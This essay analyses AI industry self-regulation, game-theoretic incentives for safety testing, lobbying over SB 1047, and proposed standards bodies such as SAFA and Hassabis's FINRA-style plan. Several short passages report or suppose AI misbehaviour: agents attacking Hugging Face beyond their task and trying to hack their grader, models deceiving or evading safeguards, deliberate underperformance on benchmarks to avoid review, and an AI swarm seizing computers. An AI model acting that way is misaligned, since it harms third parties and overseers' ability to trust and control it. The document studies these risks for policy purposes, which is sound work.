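With publicity, two companies that both test will keep testing, because stopping would lower a company's payoff from 5 to 4. Any loss from bad publicity greater than 1 is enough to keep them testing. But if both companies skip testing, they will also continue to skip it, since a company that started alone would drop from 3 to 2. Neither gets bad publicity, because neither has run the tests that would embarrass the other.

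With publicity, a company's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to test. If publicity reduces a company's payoff by *k* when it alone skips testing, and the company thinks its rival will test with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from testing and (6 − *k*)*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from skipping. Testing is better when *p* is greater than 1/*k*. If *k* is 2, the company has to think its rival is more likely than not to test. If *k* is 1.25, it has to be more than 80% sure.

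A fine above 1 on any company that skips testing makes testing the better choice whatever its rival does, so neither company has to trust the other. The main difference between publicity and law in the game is that publicity can only preserve testing that already happens, while a law can also get companies to start testing when neither does. Enforcing the law requires someone who can detect skipped tests, and the regulator might well use tests that the companies invented.

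Supporters of the race to the top could object that the game leaves out the rewards for being careful. If customers and recruits prefer the safer company, a company that tests alone should get more than 2, say 4. It would then test even if its rival didn't. But without bad publicity the rival would still get 6 by skipping, so the market could settle with one company testing and the other skipping, and neither would gain by switching. For both to test, the company that skips has to lose something as well.

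Making testing easier can have the same effect as a fine. If shared tools reduced the burden of testing by more than 1, testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, even without a fine. This is perhaps the best argument for sharing tools, though free software saves more engineering work than time. When the main drawback of testing is a later launch, sharing tools may not help enough.

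A third company that stays outside the arrangement makes it harder to keep the other two testing. Suppose it skips its tests and takes enough business from slower companies to lower the payoff of each company that tests by 1. The two original companies now get 4 each when both test, so a lone skipper has to lose more than 2 from publicity to keep them both testing. If the outsider lowers their payoffs by more than 2 each, they would be better off if they both skipped, and even a perfectly trustworthy agreement between them wouldn't be worth keeping. A fine that applied only to the original two would also have to be larger, but one that got the outsider to test as well would remove the problem.

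Publishing test results can sometimes influence a company that stays out of shared testing, because anyone can test a model that is on sale or free to download. The results will have little effect if the company's customers don't read them or don't care about them.

### Conditions for cooperation

The same reasoning applies to payoffs other than these. Askell and colleagues use the letters *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for one company's payoffs when both cooperate, when it cooperates alone, when it defects alone, and when both defect. Cooperating means investing enough in safety, and defecting means failing to. With *p* as the probability that the other company cooperates, a company should cooperate when

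*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

They derive five conditions from this, each of which makes cooperation more attractive:

- high trust, meaning a high *p*;
- shared upside, or a large benefit when everyone cooperates (*a*);
- low exposure, or a small loss for a company that cooperates alone (*b*);
- low advantage, or a small gain for a company that defects alone (*c*);
- shared downside, or a bad result for everyone when all defect (*d*).

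Mutual testing mostly affects trust, and published comparisons reduce the advantage of defecting alone. Fines also reduce that advantage, and they make the outcome worse when everyone defects. Askell and colleagues recommend joint safety research and more openness between companies, but also legal and economic incentives. They point out that drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet don't generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made carelessness expensive.

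Askell and colleagues consider a single round of the game too pessimistic, because companies release model after model and can punish a rival that cheats. Suppose the payoffs are those above, there are no fines or publicity, and once either company skips testing, both skip forever. A company that skips first then gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. It does better to keep testing if it values each round at more than a third of the one before it. That isn't a demanding condition, as long as each company can find out when the other has skipped, which mutual testing would help them do.

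The condition fails if a company thinks the next round may decide the race. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress could make AI development resemble a single round, giving companies less reason to cooperate. They also thought that closely matched leaders find it harder to cooperate because each has more to gain by cutting corners.

### The California effect

In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel described how competition can raise standards. He called this the "California effect", after the state's rules on car exhaust. Federal law let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country. The market was too large for carmakers to abandon, and once they had learned to build cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose strict rules elsewhere. In 1990 Congress raised the national standard to match California's and let the state set stricter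 limits again.

Vogel and Amodei both argue that companies that already meet a high standard have a reason to want their rivals to meet it too. But in Vogel's example, the process started with a law rather than with one carmaker embarrassing the others by building cleaner engines.

An AI developer can vary its safeguards from place to place more easily than a carmaker can run two production lines, so a rule about what a chatbot may say in one country might have no effect in another. Rules on testing should spread more easily, because once a developer has tested a model thoroughly for one large market, it has already done most of the work for the others and has the results.

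However, Askell and colleagues worried that AI companies could move to avoid national rules, and that countries would then compete to offer weaker ones. They also cited research, though, in which competition between governments raised standards.

### Did rivals copy Anthropic's safety framework?

Supporters of the race to the top most often cite safety frameworks as their example. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. It set out AI safety levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. At the third level, a model could help an unskilled person do work on biological weapons that would otherwise take something like a doctorate in virology.

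Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. That is true of OpenAI, which published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. But Google DeepMind took until May 2024, eight months after Anthropic, and Meta took 17 months.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the structure of the document as well as the idea of publishing one. Both named dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them, and linked the thresholds to safeguards. By December 2025 there were enough similar frameworks for METR to publish an updated comparison of their common elements. It is much less clear that any particular level of safety spread, because each company wrote its own thresholds and decided for itself whether a model had reached them. Two frameworks can both contain a threshold for biological weapons while one requires action much earlier than the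 other.

It is also hard to say how much of this was due to competition. *Two Anthropics*, a 2026 blog post, suggests that large companies facing similar pressure from regulators may have developed similar frameworks independently. Governments were certainly applying pressure. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris meeting.

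Anthropic's example probably influenced OpenAI, because OpenAI followed so soon after, although it may already have been working on something similar. For Meta, the summit deadline is the better explanation. Anthropic may still deserve some credit for that, because governments find it easier to ask for something a company has already done. This is close to the California effect, except that a company acted first instead of a state, and governments still did much to spread the practice.

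### Did shared tools raise standards?

A shared tool makes it harder to copy the form of safety testing without the substance, because the tool contains the method. In late 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had released costly material from its red teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) to stimulate a race to the top. It reported hundreds of thousands of free downloads of one dataset, and took this as a sign that other developers were trying to make their models safer. At most a few dozen companies were building models near the frontier, so nearly all of those downloads must have come from others, such as students, academics and automated systems. The downloads may have been useful, but they don't show whether Anthropic's main rivals tested more carefully.

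Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. Petri can generate new situations, which gives it an advantage over a fixed set of questions. Developers may train on fixed questions, deliberately or by accident, until the scores are of little use. A small developer could use Petri to run tests it would never have paid to develop itself.

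No government or summit required Anthropic to give these tools away. Competition may have played a part, since publishing safety tools helps a company's reputation, but it doesn't force a rival to use them. Standards would rise only if a rival ran Petri before a launch and then fixed what it found or delayed the launch, and it could instead ignore the results. Shared tools are therefore good evidence that methods can spread at little expense, but much weaker evidence that companies have become more careful as a result.

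### Adler's objection

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the most direct objection in an April 2025 post called "Don't rely on a 'race to the top'". He argued that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer is safe enough. He wrote in *Clear-Eyed AI* that making frontier AI safe enough requires us to "lift up the floor" with minimum safety practices. Adler accepted that competition leads to some improvements, because customers complain about unreliable models and companies hurry to fix them. But some developers may adopt a necessary practice late, or never.

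This matters most for dangers that a single developer could cause. Suppose that in a given year, four of five developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and the fifth has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is about 5.4%. If the four careful developers halve their risk, the total chance falls only to about 5.2%. If the careless one instead reduces its risk to 1%, the total falls to about 1.4%. So a race to the top among the companies most interested in safety could succeed completely and still leave most of the danger in place.

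The usual reply is that a race to the top and law are compatible. In June 2026 Amodei called existing transparency laws insufficient and asked for "more serious and binding regulation", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His proposal would require developers to put frontier models through rigorous testing and auditing, and would let the authorities block or reverse the release of a model that failed. OpenAI has also written that technical work inside individual companies won't be enough without shared standards, including on when to slow or stop development.

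This is a good reply, but making it means accepting Adler's point. The race to the top then has a more limited role. Leading companies find out which tests work and show that a business can afford them, and governments then make everyone else use them. Karpf argues that regulation shapes market incentives in the first place. If so, a law could also improve the race among the leaders by reducing what a company can gain from being careless.

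### Does a careful company speed up the race?

Another objection is that Anthropic can only influence its rivals by building the technology it considers dangerous. According to *Two Anthropics*, a company has to stay at the frontier to raise its rivals' standards, but they have less reason to copy it once it starts taking their revenue and contracts. A strong new competitor may also give every other company a reason to hurry, which is consistent with the warning by Askell and colleagues about closely matched leaders.

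Anthropic is now a strong competitor. In September 2026 Karpf noted that the company had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Its founders also helped start the race they now want to slow. Amodei worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and said the group that founded Anthropic was among the first to recognize that models keep improving with more data and computing power.

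Amodei replies that powerful AI was coming anyway, and that if careful developers stay out, the world either loses the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments. When many companies and countries can build it, Amodei adds, the risks depend heavily on how they do so, including how they test their safeguards and whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back. A company that builds nothing also can't show that a safety practice is compatible with commercial success.

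How strong this reply is depends on how much Anthropic sped up AI development. If other companies would have reached the same point a month later without it, better safety methods could easily be worth the lost month. If they would have needed two more years, the methods would have to be very good, because researchers and governments could have used that time to prepare. Amodei now thinks that investing in safety isn't enough and that companies must also improve their models more slowly. That partly accepts the objection, since a race to the top can improve safety practices while the models still improve too fast for those practices to keep up.

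In the talk CFR published, Amodei described the years since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI as "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. But the two companies have been competing the whole time, and Anthropic may be one of the reasons OpenAI hurried, so we can't use OpenAI to see what would have happened without Anthropic.

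## The case that cooperation takes the place of regulation

Amodei wants companies to raise each other's standards and governments to make those standards binding. Critics of cooperation think that the better companies appear to be at policing each other, the less likely governments are to act.

The argument applies even if the tests are good and the companies are sincere. Tests that find real faults and lead to repairs are much better at persuading people that they don't need a law than sham tests, which would probably fool few people for long. The companies could then make their own models safer and still leave the public worse off, because a law would also have covered careless developers and stayed in force after the companies lost interest.

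### How cooperation could head off a law

Cooperation could reduce public demand for rules, which tends to rise when something goes wrong and fade later. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Reuters reported a "sudden groundswell" in favor of federal intervention (*Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation*, 2026). If companies announce a joint testing program at such a moment, they reassure people without a law, and by the time anyone can tell whether the program works, the public may be worrying about something else.

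Legislators have limited time, and voluntary cooperation gives them a respectable reason to spend it on other issues. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, described self-regulation as a potentially powerful way for an industry to forestall government rules by showing legislators that it can police itself. In 2024, opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 used AI companies' promises this way. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models adopt safety plans and submit to audits. OpenAI's letter opposing the bill (2024) and a coalition letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024) both cited the voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to the White House the year before. In an earlier letter published by SIIA (2024), industry groups said they shared the bill's goal but thought the federal government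 was dealing with the issue.

The federal efforts that OpenAI listed turned out to be a poor substitute. It cited an executive order by President Joe Biden and three bills in Congress that it supported. Trump revoked the order five months later, and Congress passed none of the bills. OpenAI also wrote that it had "signed on to" the order, but companies don't sign executive orders. It had signed the voluntary commitments, three months before the order was issued.

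Cooperation can also weaken a law that does pass, because legislators who don't know how to test a model will probably borrow the tests that companies already use. Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at UC Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies making promises to the White House wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender suggested that the promises were vague because the companies wouldn't agree to anything more specific. A law based on those promises might also be vague.

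Company-written standards can also be too strict. Fortune (2024) described fears of regulatory capture, in which rules benefit a few leading developers at the expense of competitors or the public. For example, a standard that required a hundred full-time testers might put a start-up out of business, while Google could easily afford it.

Finally, few people know how to test a frontier model, and companies can pay them far more than governments can. OpenAI's letter cited this shortage as a reason against state regulation, because states would compete with federal agencies for staff. By the same logic, an industry body that hires the best testers leaves fewer for governments. Those it hires may also be less free to advise legislators. Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft, said in GeekWire's *Bill Gates, in his own words* that people in the industry who admit AI might do harm are told they are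 "hurting our PR". Gates named nobody, so it's hard to judge how common this is.

### The economics of pre-emption

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic theory of how companies can pre-empt regulation. In this theory, people who want a law have to organize, learn about the subject and lobby, which takes time and money. If companies voluntarily do enough before such a campaign begins, a law would add too little public benefit to make the campaign worthwhile.

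Economists had long studied how a company keeps a competitor out of its market, usually by making sure the competitor would earn little there. Maxwell and colleagues treat the public as a possible entrant into politics, which companies keep out by making the public better off.

Suppose a law would require 10 units of safety, each worth 1 to the public, and the campaign to pass it would cost the public 4. The public would gain 6 overall, so it would campaign. But if the companies voluntarily provide 6 units, the law would add only 4, which equals the cost of the campaign, so the public would gain nothing by campaigning. The table also assumes that each unit costs the companies 0.5.

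| Outcome | Units of safety | Public's net gain | Companies' cost | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law passed after a campaign | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Voluntary safety, no law | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Law passed without a campaign | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The public does as well from the voluntary arrangement as from a costly campaign, and the companies save 2. So pre-emption doesn't always cheat the public, and Maxwell and colleagues worked out when it leaves both sides better off once the costs of politics are included. But the companies still provide 6 units instead of 10, although each missing unit is worth twice what it costs. The public would do much better if it could get a law without a campaign.

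The campaign in this example is certain to succeed. If it instead had a probability *q* of success, the companies could prevent it by providing 10 − 4/*q* units. They would need to provide 2 units if the chance of success were 50%, and none if it were 40% or less.

More generally, if the law would require *L* units of safety, and a campaign for it costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, the companies must provide *L* − *c*/*q* units to avoid the law. This amount falls if legislators would rather wait, which lowers *q*, or if independent experts are scarce, which raises *c*. It may also fall if the companies write the standards, since that may lower *L*. For example, if *L* falls from 10 to 8 and *c* rises from 4 to 5, 3 units are enough even when a campaign is certain to succeed. And if people overestimate how much the companies already do, they may not campaign even when it would be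 worth it.

The arrangement also fails if the companies cut back on testing once the threat has passed. Suppose the campaign ends and they drop from 6 units to 3. A new campaign would bring the public 7 more units at a cost of 4, so in theory the fear of one should keep the companies at 6. But the public has to notice the cut, which is difficult when the companies do the testing. Restarting a campaign may also cost more than continuing one, because its staff have found other jobs and the bill's sponsors have turned to other issues. If a second campaign would cost 8, the public would do better to put up with 3 units, half of what it had accepted in place of a law.

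Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on releases of toxic chemicals. Using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, they found that companies reduced their releases more when the threat was greater. This supports the idea that companies act voluntarily to avoid a law, and suggests that they would do less if the threat faded. However, federal law required factories to report these releases, so the public could see if a company's releases were rising. Pollution equipment also tends to stay in place once installed, whereas an AI developer can drop a safety test from one model to the next.

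*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported on a review for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. This fits the theory, but competition could equally well have led the companies to do this, even if the threat of a law had never changed.

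### Tegmark, Gates and Clegg

In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who chairs the Future of Life Institute, blamed AI companies for the competitive pressure they complain about. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said. He argued that the companies had stalled any broad regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic had just narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, and Tegmark called it the most striking case because it had always talked most about safety. A few months earlier, he had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and were still lobbying against binding safety standards.

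Tegmark's argument is a serious challenge to any company that says it would test more if its rivals did. Such a company should want a law that fines every company for skipping tests, because the law would give its rivals a reason to test too. But it isn't clear that the companies could have got such a law by asking for it. SB 1047 also faced opposition from investors, more than 130 start-up founders, and members of Congress such as Nancy Pelosi. Tegmark also says all the companies gave in to the same incentives, which overlooks how differently they behaved when legislators proposed bills.

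Bill Gates is more concerned with the scale of the danger. In August 2026 he published an essay on the risks of AI and gave The New York Times an interview, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). He rejected "self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented" and said he was dumbfounded by the voluntary measures that the White House and the industry were developing.

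His main reason was that the industry had named milestones that would call for more caution, such as AI escaping its creators' control or producing recipes for biological weapons, and had then ignored them. Gates thinks companies are responding to market incentives that may conflict with what is best for society. He wants mandatory reviews of any AI system that someone could use to start a pandemic, and international agreements on extreme risks.

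A month later, Gates told NBC that safeguards and monitoring have "to be a required thing" and called on Congress to legislate. He didn't oppose a "kill switch" that would let federal authorities halt a model, but thought it would not be enough without other safeguards. He also said that nobody thinks self-regulation is enough, which is an exaggeration, since Trump had publicly dismissed calls for new AI laws. Gates conceded that his wealth and his record as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive may make him a flawed messenger.

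Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs until early 2025, makes a more political argument. *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) reports his remarks at a conference in Amsterdam in September 2026. Clegg said companies could not expect to go on marking their own homework for another 10 or 20 years. He described an "almost pitchfork rebellion" against AI, which had led to the cancellation of many American data center projects. He expects the backlash to get worse unless baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability apply to everybody.

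Clegg would accept less than Gates would, however. He said that such standards don't necessarily mean testing models before release, and he called the EU's AI Act a "dog's dinner" because legislators had designed it before ChatGPT and then added new parts. His account of the backlash also counts against the theory that cooperation lowers public demand for rules. If people are angry enough to stop data centers after three years of voluntary commitments, the commitments can't have reassured them much.

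### How the companies responded to actual bills

A company risks nothing by saying it favors regulation, so its response to a particular bill is better evidence of its motives. SB 1047 is a useful case because companies had already promised to do much of what it required. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, said that it "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing", namely testing large models for catastrophic risks, according to TechYes' *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*.

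OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. It argued that national security was a matter for the federal government, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticized a single provision. He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to giving state officials responsibility for risks such as biological weapons but didn't argue against the safety duties themselves.

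A preference for federal law is reasonable, since one set of rules is easier to follow than fifty, but it protects the public only if Congress acts. The Institute for Law & AI (2025) published a commentary arguing that federal rules are usually better, but that insisting on them to the exclusion of the states was a mistake for AI safety. In its letter on SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) agreed that these risks might in theory be best handled at the federal level, but doubted that Congress would act in time. It expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years. More than two years later, Congress hasn't passed any of the three serious bills before it.

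Google and Meta also criticized SB 1047. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google wrote that it would make the state one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. (A Reuters story carried by ThePrint attributes a similar remark to Meta.) Their formal positions were milder than OpenAI's. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that a California Assembly committee analysis listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended and Meta as having "concerns". Clegg ran Meta's global affairs at the time and criticized self-regulation only after he left.

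Anthropic was more favorable to the bill. In July 2024 it offered its support if legislators amended the bill, mainly by replacing most enforcement before harm occurred with deterrence, so that developers would face consequences afterwards if their safety plans were inadequate. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that Anthropic wasn't certain but thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and Newsom then vetoed it.

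A critic could say that Anthropic weakened the bill and then gave it only lukewarm support. Anthropic said that safety methods were changing too fast for detailed rules, but that such rules might make more sense in two or three years. It has kept roughly to that timetable, as Amodei now wants governments to be able to block a dangerous model before it harms anyone.

In 2025, California legislators proposed a narrower bill, SB 53, which focused on transparency. Anthropic supported it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended. Google and Meta are both members of CCIA, and companies can oppose a bill through a trade association without doing so in their own names.

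The companies also disagreed about whether the federal government should override state AI laws. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that AI companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state laws, which is a clear example of what the critics fear. Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier AI. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation a few months later, Amodei opposed it in The New York Times as too blunt, because there was no federal law to take the place of state regulation.

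AI companies and their executives have funded both sides of the political fight over regulation. Leading the Future, a political group opposed to strict state rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own political groups with similar aims. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation. Anthropic's donation counts against the idea that every company cooperates on safety to avoid a law. But Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive, because a company that already pays for a lot of safety work loses less from a law that makes its rivals do the same.

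### When there is no law to displace

Cooperation can't displace a law that would never have passed. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) examines agreements in which a government gives companies publicity and modest technical help for meeting environmental goals. Earlier economists had seen such agreements as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation. Lyon suggests that they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition makes a stronger policy, such as a tax, impossible. If so, scrapping the agreement wouldn't make the tax any more likely.

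The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI seems to have started in much the same way. According to Stan, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. On this account, the companies didn't invent the authority to escape supervision. It could still help them avoid it later, if lobbyists tell a Congress more willing to regulate that the authority is already doing the job.

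Some defenders of voluntary commitments see them as an early stage of regulation. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that their value depends on how they fit into the wider system by which industries and governments ensure safety. Wildeford adds that existing law already covers some misuse of AI. When a political consultant cloned President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting, the Federal Communications Commission took action against the consultant without a new AI law. This is a fair point about fraud and fake phone calls, but it is less reassuring about a catastrophe, where punishing someone afterwards would be of little use.

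A regulator also needs tests that work, and cooperation between rivals can help provide them. If a government had written the flawed grader from OpenAI's 2025 tests into law, it would have penalized good behavior. But legislators can pass laws before every test is reliable. SB 1047, for example, would have left the details of each safety plan to the company, while requiring it to be honest about the plan.

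## The case for an industry standards body under public authority

Supporters of the third position accept much of both arguments. They want the companies to write the rules, and a public authority to approve the rules and back the penalties. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal of this kind on 14 July 2026.

### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asked the United States to set up a federally overseen standards body for the most capable models. Industry would provide most of the funding, because large-scale testing requires expensive experts and a lot of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who let anyone download their models.

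The body would choose benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and set thresholds on them. Any model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether people could download it. Its developer would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories, would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. Weaker models, including those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

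At first, developers would take part voluntarily. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the American market. The body would also build its own secret tests, since developers can train their models on tests they helped to write. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

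Starting with voluntary tests is sensible, because it gives people time to find mistakes like those of OpenAI's grader in 2025 before they can keep a product off the market. But Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests had become reliable, or by when. If the companies had a large say in that decision, they could prolong the voluntary stage for as long as they liked. A developer whose model was close to the threshold for review could also train it to do slightly worse on the benchmarks and so avoid the review. Hassabis expects the frontier label to carry prestige, but a company that thinks its model will fail the safety tests might be willing to do without it.

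### How FINRA works

Hassabis's model was FINRA, which oversees the firms that buy and sell securities for American investors. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Its power comes from a 1938 federal law, the Maloney Act, which let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and discipline their own members. FINRA took its present form in 2007.

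Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join FINRA, so a firm that dislikes the rules can't leave and keep doing that business. Brokers must also pass exams and register.

FINRA then inspects each member firm at least once every four years, or more often if the firm looks risky. Its examiners can demand records and testimony. When they find a violation, FINRA can bring a case before a hearing panel, which may fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. An expelled firm has to stop dealing with the public as a broker. It can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

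FINRA writes its own rules but has to file each one with the SEC, which normally publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change the rules itself or withdraw FINRA's registration.

This supervision is legally important. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel one firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body can't hold that much power without a government check. The same reasoning would presumably apply to an AI standards body with the power to ban models. Congress would have to let officials review each ban, and would have to specify whether the developer could sell the model during the review.

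Without a law, an AI body could copy FINRA's committees and procedures but not most of its powers.

| Feature | FINRA | An AI body without legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires nearly all firms to join | Developers join and leave as they like |
| Inspection | Members must hand over records | Members show what they have agreed to show |
| Fines | Members pay or lose the right to trade | Members pay if their contract says so, and can resign |
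| Expulsion | The firm's brokerage business closes | The developer loses a seal of approval and keeps selling |
| Approval of rules | The SEC | The body's own board or members |

Contracts could make up for some of this. If the federal government bought only models that the body had certified, or insurers charged more to cover uncertified ones, expulsion would be expensive. Cloud companies could also refuse to host uncertified models, but an agreement among them to do so would probably raise problems under competition law. Uncertainty about that law already discourages companies from cooperating on safety, according to an article in Lawfare.

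The courts could also give private standards some force. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* recommends relying on the duty of care, an old common-law principle that anyone who provides a product must anticipate and try to reduce the harm it may do. A judge deciding whether a developer had been careful could consider the industry's own standards. But the judge could find those standards inadequate, and the case would usually come after the harm.

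### From a public body to a private one

Hassabis wanted the body to be working by the end of 2026 and called the signals from the administration "very positive", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after he published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (recounted in Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Later that month, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reported that support for the idea was building.

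According to 李, the draft executive order for a public-private body stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed the idea. The White House then left it to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to act first. Even the original plan would probably have been weaker than FINRA, because a president can tell federal agencies to work with a standards body, but almost certainly only Congress can require every developer to join one.

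Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already discussed a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. As of early December, they don't appear to have launched the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

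SAFA would have four main jobs, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) and 李. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, decide what qualifications auditors of models and companies need, and turn the companies' existing voluntary commitments into specific practices.

Defining those commitments may be the most useful of the four. If SAFA replaced the companies' separate thresholds for, say, help with biological weapons with one threshold and one test, outsiders could tell when a company had broken its commitment. That would help even if SAFA could not punish anyone, provided it published the results.

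The companies haven't said what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules, as Stan notes. They also haven't settled how membership would work. SAFA would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation, but 李 reports that the organizers don't expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round. Meta, whose chief executive helped to stop the public version, might therefore also stay outside the private one, at least until its models reached the thresholds for evaluation.

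It isn't clear who would run the tests, either. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already runs some. Members of the group planning SAFA reportedly doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up, and some want to add tests to the ones it runs. That could work well if CAISI kept the tests that depend on classified knowledge, such as those on nuclear weapons, and SAFA ran the rest. But a developer that had passed SAFA's tests could use the result to dispute a worse one from CAISI, and nobody has said which result would count.

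### Amodei's plan for testing and pacing

In the September essay, Amodei asked for common tests and gave two reasons to slow the improvement of models as well. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

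People had called for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks it made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one would behave. Today's models are capable enough to study, so an extra year or two could be put to good use. (Amodei doesn't want companies to stop training models, only to take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it.)

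The plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company, as Anthropic has already promised to do. They check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they let AI advance unchecked. Amodei says that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
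- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

The embedded evaluators would fill a gap in Hassabis's proposal. A review in the month before a model goes on sale can easily come too late for an accident during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A company also takes risks long before release when it uses its strongest models internally to write code or train the next generation. An evaluator working inside the company has at least a chance of noticing these problems.

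Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf is right about Anthropic's voluntary scheme, because an evaluator the company has invited in can complain but can't fine it or stop a training run. The objection is less fair to the plan as a whole, because Amodei also asked governments to require the other developers to accept evaluators. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier.

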